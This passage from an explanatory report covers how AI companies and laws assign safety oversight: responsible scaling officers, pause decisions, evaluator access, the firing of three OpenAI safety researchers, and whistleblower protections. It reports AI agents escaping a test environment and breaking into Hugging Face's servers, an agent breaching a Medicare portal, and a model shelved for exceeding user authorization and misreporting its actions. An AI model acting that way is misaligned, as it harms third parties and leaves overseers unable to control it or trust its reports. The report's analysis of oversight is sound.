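Anthropic has also interpreted the threshold in a way that brought the company more scrutiny. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The statement appeared in an amended version of its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Misleading investors in a prospectus is illegal, so the disclosure may owe more to securities law than to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

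An earlier amendment, on 2 November, acknowledged that Anthropic had previously failed to notice an acceleration until after it happened. It also warned that the company might rewrite the policy, according to *Anthropic* (2026), from the news digest Ghosts in the Machine.

### What the officer can still stop

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop development. The company plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, more thorough tests of Claude's behaviour and an outside review of its risk reports. It must delay development only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. For example, if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable model, it must wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

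In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research.

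This argument may be right, but it weakens the officer's position. In 2023 an officer who wanted a pause could point to a written commitment and say that the company had no choice. Now the officer would often have to persuade the chief executive that a pause is worthwhile, even though competitors may not follow. A German radiation protection officer can at least make management put its refusal in writing and send it to the regulator.

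Anthropic made explicit in April that it can still pause voluntarily. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up revenue for safety without a regulator's order. It is weak evidence about the safety officer's power, because the harder test is a pause that the chief executive doesn't want.

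### The officer compared with a hospital's

The five questions from the start give the following comparison with the radiation safety officer in a US hospital.

| Question | Radiation safety officer | Responsible Scaling Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the officer? | Management, but a permanent successor needs a licence amendment | The company; the policy sets no conditions for removal |
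| What can the officer stop? | Any unsafe operation, under federal rules | Development and release decisions that need the officer's approval, under company rules |
| Who has to hear about problems? | The NRC or a state regulator, by fixed deadlines | The board and the trust; the public gets redacted risk reports |
| What happens if management disagrees? | No set procedure, but the NRC can investigate and fine the hospital | No set procedure |
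| Who judges competence? | The regulator, against written qualifications | The company; the policy lists no qualifications |

The obvious criticism of Anthropic's arrangement is that a senior executive can't be an independent check on the company. A co-founder presumably owns shares in it and has spent years building it. A chief science officer may have to assess the risks of research he helped direct. US hospitals create a similar weakness when they let a doctor who treats patients with radioactive material also serve as the radiation safety officer. Anthropic bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, but it doesn't bar the officer who signs the report from having one.

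The argument for appointing a co-founder is that a junior officer would be more independent but less effective. Biosafety staff often struggle to get executives to listen, and the officer in Philadelphia could not persuade the hospital's committee. A co-founder has direct access to the chief executive, understands the research, and would be embarrassing to dismiss.

Each argument is right about a different failure. Seniority helps an officer who is being ignored, but it doesn't make an officer want to object. A co-founder in the post is more likely to fail by not objecting, because he has the standing to object but also much to lose from a delay. The company could keep a senior officer and add a less senior deputy who has no role in research and sends written objections straight to the trust.

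### OpenAI and the model it shelved

OpenAI relies more on committees than on one named officer. Its counterpart to Anthropic's policy is the Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence on a model and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This power is part of agreements OpenAI reached with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it changed its corporate structure in October 2025, so the company can't quietly remove it by editing its own document. That makes it closer to a hospital officer's stop authority than anything in Anthropic's policy. But directors are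 not in the building every day, and they depend on staff to tell them when something needs to be halted.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). People had expected the model to power ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, from October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026). One tested whether the model stayed within what users had authorized, and the other tested whether it reported its own actions accurately.

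These are serious faults in an agent. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal went well beyond its task, and such a breach would be harder to find if the agent also misreported its actions.

It is less clear who made the decision, which could have been the chief executive on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, the board's committee, or managers applying an ordinary standard for product releases. It is also unclear which rule was applied. The 2025 framework's main thresholds concern dangerous abilities, namely help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model can fail both of Jain's evaluations without crossing any of these thresholds, so the "bar" may have been an internal standard that OpenAI could lower for the next model.

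The decision is still one of the best pieces of evidence that internal safety tests can stop a major release, because cancelling a flagship model a few weeks before its launch is expensive and awkward. But if safety staff had objected to an earlier model and been overruled, the public would have seen an ordinary launch. To judge how much the tests influence releases, outsiders would need to know how often OpenAI has released a model against its advisers' recommendation. Publishing an annual count would reveal very little that competitors could use.

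Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, also uses committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council approve the company's response to a dangerous capability. As at OpenAI, an employee who disagrees with the outcome cannot hold a single officer responsible for it.

### What outside rules require

Governments have started to turn these voluntary policies into law. GovAI notes that the EU's AI Act and laws in California and New York built on company frameworks like Anthropic's.

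The EU goes furthest in specifying who should do what. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission can fine them if they don't. A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply by other means. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code.

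Under the code, companies must define who is responsible for managing these risks at every level of the organization. The Commission will presume that a company has done this properly if it adopts the following division of labour, where appropriate to the risks:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees the company's handling of the risks.
- Executives who run research or product development manage the risks that their work creates.
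- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and must not also run research or product development.
- An internal auditor or similar person checks whether the arrangements are adequate.

The monitoring executive is senior enough to be heard but doesn't run the projects under review. This is a better answer to the argument over seniority than choosing between a powerful insider and an independent junior. Under this scheme, a chief science officer who also served as the Responsible Scaling Officer could reasonably manage the risks, but would be badly placed to do the monitoring.

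The code's job titles are only examples, though, and the regulator doesn't approve the person or check their qualifications. Companies must describe how they have assigned responsibility in a document that goes to the Commission's AI Office. The office can see from it who is supposed to be in charge, much as NIH can from the biosafety committee roster. The requirement doesn't stop a company from replacing an executive who objects too often.

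The AI Act gives one person who isn't a safety officer a duty to contact the regulator. A company based outside the EU must appoint an authorized representative inside it, who checks that the technical documentation exists and deals with the AI Office. If the representative has reason to think the company is breaking its obligations under the Act, they must end the arrangement and immediately tell the office why. That notice is a strong signal, rather like the German rejection letter. But the representative may be a law firm that has never seen the company's test results, and the people who have seen them have no equivalent duty under the Act.

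California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance that will ensure they follow it. The law doesn't require them to appoint a safety officer, but the state can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that breaks its own framework. This makes a company's promises somewhat more like a regulator's rules, although the company can still rewrite its framework. If it makes a significant change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

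This penalty may largely not apply to the Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic says it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The officer could therefore be enforcing different rules from the state. New York's RAISE Act came closer to requiring an officer. The version legislators first passed, in June 2025, required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, but later amendments made the act more like California's.

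In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a law on advanced AI. One is that companies should host embedded evaluators, outsiders with the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic has already begun working with some voluntarily. Like an internal officer, an embedded evaluator could see a team switch off its monitoring, but the evaluator wouldn't depend on the company for a promotion. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, though, the company can ask the evaluator to leave.

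## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers and the laws protecting AI safety staff

OpenAI has also promised to host independent embedded evaluators. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September 2026 that they would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI had fired three of its safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's technical contact at the company. That researcher says OpenAI objected to the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. No regulator had defined what an employee in his position must or may tell an outside evaluator.

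### Two accounts of the dismissals

In July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of the dismissed researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, worked on OpenAI's side of the investigation. Korbak dealt with METR on technical questions. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

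The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the firings on 1 October. A week later the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI responded on 9 October, saying an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). OpenAI also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations. It gave no specifics and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

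The researchers gave their own accounts in social media posts and in Korbak, Wang and Balesni's letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, in conversation and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. His answer is that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had permission to use the account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
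- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which largely means keeping their written reasoning readable enough for people to spot misbehaviour. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

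All three deny leaking to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that OpenAI was using a new model design that might be harder to monitor. They say the article undermined their attempts to get companies to agree limits on such designs. They also mention a rumour about a board-level memo that someone had shared, and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

### What is established and what isn't

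Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired the three, that Korbak was METR's contact, or that the company's official reason is how they handled information. Wang acknowledges opening an email she shouldn't have seen. The two sides disagree about whether any of the three broke a rule and whether that was the real reason OpenAI fired them.

Much depends on how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but Korbak and colleagues write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that internal policies "were being developed in real time". Both could be true, because a company can clearly ban sending confidential material outside and still have no settled rule on what to tell an investigator it has invited in. An employee who answers that investigator's questions may then be doing their job and breaking the ban at the same time.

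The public evidence doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. Each dismissal had a separate explanation, which could mean that an honest investigation found several unrelated breaches, or that someone went looking for reasons. Wang's case fits the theory about METR least well, because access to an executive's inbox, granted for recruiting, has little to do with outside evaluators. Balesni apparently decided for himself which details were sensitive, and an employer could reasonably want somebody else to check. Korbak's account is the most troubling for OpenAI, but it rests on a conversation with no written record.

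Employers rarely publish the findings of a personnel investigation, partly because the people they dismissed might sue, so OpenAI's silence about the details is not evidence of a bad motive. Whatever the motive, the silence is a problem for the safety staff who still work there. They know that three colleagues lost their jobs over information handling, but they can't find out from the public statements what to do differently. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations, which is a reasonable request even if all three broke the rules.

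### An evaluator with access by agreement

METR is a nonprofit with no authority, so its involvement does not make this a case of dual accountability, in which an employee answers to both an employer and an outside authority. METR is funded by donations, and it says that AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them.

Agreements with the companies also limit what METR can publish. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before publication. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR is open about these conditions, which helps readers judge its findings, but a regulator would not accept them.

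Korbak answered only to OpenAI. He had the company's policies and his own judgement to guide him, and when he and the company disagreed about what those policies allowed, the company decided. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the university's responsible official phoned the select agent programme after a hose came loose. The university could hardly have called that a breach of confidence, because the programme regulated the work.

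OpenAI published rules for outside assessors on 22 September, after METR's report and shortly before the firings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the rules list four areas to examine and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Asking for time to fix a security hole is sensible, but OpenAI was writing the instructions for its own assessors.

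### The November pilot

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) and will set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months.

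Their other fear, that evaluators would get narrower access, seems better supported. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can see OpenAI's internal messaging system. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

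Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the programme, since nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, but judged that it fell short of Altman's pledge.

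Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce takes no payment and can report which requests for access OpenAI refused. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. The full, unredacted findings go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which also hears disputes the two sides can't resolve.

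Under these terms, employees can now find out whether they are on the list, which gives them some of the clarity the letter asked for. But the list works against one of the main reasons for having evaluators on site, because an engineer who has seen a team switch off its monitoring is quite likely to be someone nobody thought to approve in advance.

### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, also adds a section on employees to the state's Labor Code. That section applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

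The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harmful theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get round safeguards in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Korbak and Balesni would probably have been covered, and perhaps Wang, who had helped to lead work on structured arguments for a model's safety. An engineer in another department who happens to find the same problem might not be. Contractors don't seem to be covered either, although the comparable rules for nuclear materials protect them.

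SB 53 bars a developer from punishing a covered employee for a disclosure, or using a policy or contract to prevent one, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The same protections apply if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules, for example by ignoring its own safety framework or making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. In both cases, an employee with reasonable cause is protected even if the belief turns out to be wrong.

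A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain type, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. This definition is hard to meet for much of what safety staff worry about. A gradual decline in how well people can monitor a model's reasoning is serious, for example, but an employee would struggle to show that it is already a "specific and substantial" danger on that scale. It would often be easier to show that the company had broken a promise in its framework.

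The law lists four recipients:

- the California attorney general
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide a reasonable internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation. Every quarter, they must share reports and responses with their officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. The channels Anthropic set up for its own policy are similar, but state law requires this one, so the company can't abolish it.

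An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and must show that the protected disclosure probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can order temporary relief during the case and can award legal fees to an employee who wins. The two sides still argue over the employer's reasons, a dispute that German dismissal protection largely avoids, but the employer bears most of the burden of proof.

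### A disclosure to a manager, to METR and to the attorney general

Suppose a safety researcher at a large AI company in San Francisco discovers that a team switched off monitoring of internal AI agents for a month. The company promised in its published framework to monitor these agents at all times. She has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, because the law requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

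She could tell her manager, which SB 53 protects because the manager has authority over her. If the company fires her two weeks later for "poor communication", she can point to the timing, and the company has to prove that it would have fired her anyway. She would be less protected if she only told a friend on another team who has no authority to investigate. The company may also fix the monitoring without telling anyone, which SB 53 would often allow.

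Or she could tell a METR evaluator working on site. METR is not on the list of recipients, so SB 53 doesn't protect her, and the company can enforce its confidentiality rules against her. The law says "covered employee", and METR's staff are not employees of the company, though a lawyer might argue that the company's request for METR to investigate made them equivalent to colleagues with authority to investigate. California courts also let people sue over dismissals that violate public policy, but a judge might ask why legislators left private evaluators off the list if they wanted to protect talks with them.

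The order of her conversations could therefore decide the case. If she told her manager first and METR afterwards, only the first disclosure is protected. The company would say it fired her for talking to METR. It would have to prove this convincingly, but a record of that conversation might be enough. If she spoke only to METR, she would have no claim under SB 53.

Her third option is to report to the attorney general through a state hotline for whistleblowers. SB 53 protects her, and no contract with her employer can stop her from reporting. Federal trade secrets law also grants immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation. She should still be careful about what she takes, because she could easily justify a page from the monitoring log but not a copy of everything on her laptop.

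The attorney general can seek penalties but runs a prosecutor's office, not a technical inspectorate, and might take months to act on a report that an on-site evaluator could check that afternoon. The law therefore protects an employee who talks to people with power over the company, but doesn't cover conversations with the people most likely to understand the problem quickly.

If Korbak's account is right, his position was closest to the second version, except that OpenAI had assigned him to talk to METR. That assignment may help him argue that he did nothing wrong, but it doesn't make METR a recipient under SB 53. Balesni's discussions with board members and executives are more like the first version. They might qualify if he reported a specific danger or a violation, but the letter doesn't establish that he did.

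### Other protections in December 2026

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects all employees who report a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to someone at work who can deal with it. It applies even if reporting is part of the employee's job, which matters for safety staff. It doesn't mention private evaluators, and it doesn't protect reports of dangers that are legal.

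These laws cover different kinds of warnings, as a lawsuit against xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, shows. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that the engineer, who sued in a California state court, alleges he repeatedly warned about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks. SB 53 would not cover a warning about bias unless it also revealed a catastrophic risk or a breach of the transparency rules. Section 1102.5 might cover it if he reasonably believed the bias was illegal.

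New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has no equivalent section on employees, but the state's ordinary labour law is in some ways broader than SB 53. It protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who tell a supervisor or a public body about a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger does not have to involve a minimum of 50 casualties. Workers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body.

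No federal law specifically protects staff who report dangers from AI. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, so it could help someone who reports that a company is misleading investors about a model's risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect employees and contractors who tell the government or their company about AI security vulnerabilities or serious dangers. It does not appear to have become law. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that OpenAI's firings show the risk of relying on the companies. He is not a neutral source, because he helps AI whistleblowers, but he is right that federal law has gaps.

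The European Union has the broadest rules. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, trainees and job applicants, who can report inside the company or to an authority. People who go public are protected only in limited circumstances, such as when the authority has failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. If someone reports a breach and then suffers harm at work, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise.

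The directive also lets an employer hire an outside organization to run its internal reporting channel. A company in the EU could in principle hire an evaluator to do this, and a report to the evaluator would then have legal protection. This would protect someone in Korbak's position more than anything in SB 53 does, but only if the company chose to do it. A researcher in San Francisco could send a report to the EU's AI Office but would probably struggle to get a Californian job back under European law.

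### The case for confidentiality

OpenAI has legitimate reasons to control what its staff tell evaluators. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so a careless remark about a training method could help a competitor. A precise description of a gap in monitoring is useful to anyone who wants to exploit the gap, including an AI agent that later reads the description online. An executive's emails may contain medical details or the terms of an unannounced deal.

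Trust also affects how much access evaluators get. Companies grant that access voluntarily, and managers have a good reason to refuse it if they think staff will tell evaluators whatever they like. Neither a researcher who cares a lot about openness nor a manager with a launch date is the ideal person to decide alone what is sensitive.

These are good arguments for using secure channels and choosing recipients carefully, but weaker ones for letting the company decide everything. Laboratories send the select agent programme their floor plans and the names of dangerous pathogens they hold, and the programme can keep that information from the public. The trade secrets immunity also relies on disclosure in confidence. Transluce's agreement partly follows this approach by sending the unredacted findings to a board committee, but the committee belongs to OpenAI's own foundation. GovAI's *Embedded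 Assessments for Frontier AI*, published ten days before news of the dismissals broke, recommended that companies set up clear ways to escalate problems and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

### Permission to speak and a duty to report

These laws protect people who choose to speak, but none of them requires an AI safety researcher to tell the government anything. SB 53 requires the company itself to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

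Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the same office, but it isn't on the list of recipients for protected disclosures. An employee who contacts it would have to rely for protection on section 1102.5, which covers violations of law but not dangers that break no law.

When the law only permits an employee to speak, speaking is a choice that the employer and colleagues can see as disloyal. A legal duty to speak would remove that choice and much of the blame. If the law had required Korbak to fully answer METR's questions about the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could not have punished him for answering them. It could still have objected to how he answered, for instance if he had sent files through an insecure account.

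As with biosafety officers, a duty to report could make colleagues more guarded and expose the employee to a penalty. It might also be less effective than intended, since the responsible official at Texas A&M had a duty to ensure that the university reported the *Brucella* infection, and the university still took a year to do so. Permission to report, by contrast, helps only people who are willing to risk a lawsuit against a much richer employer.

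A duty to report also needs a recipient with the legal authority to demand answers and keep them confidential. METR can't fill that role under its current agreements because it sees only what the companies agree to show it.
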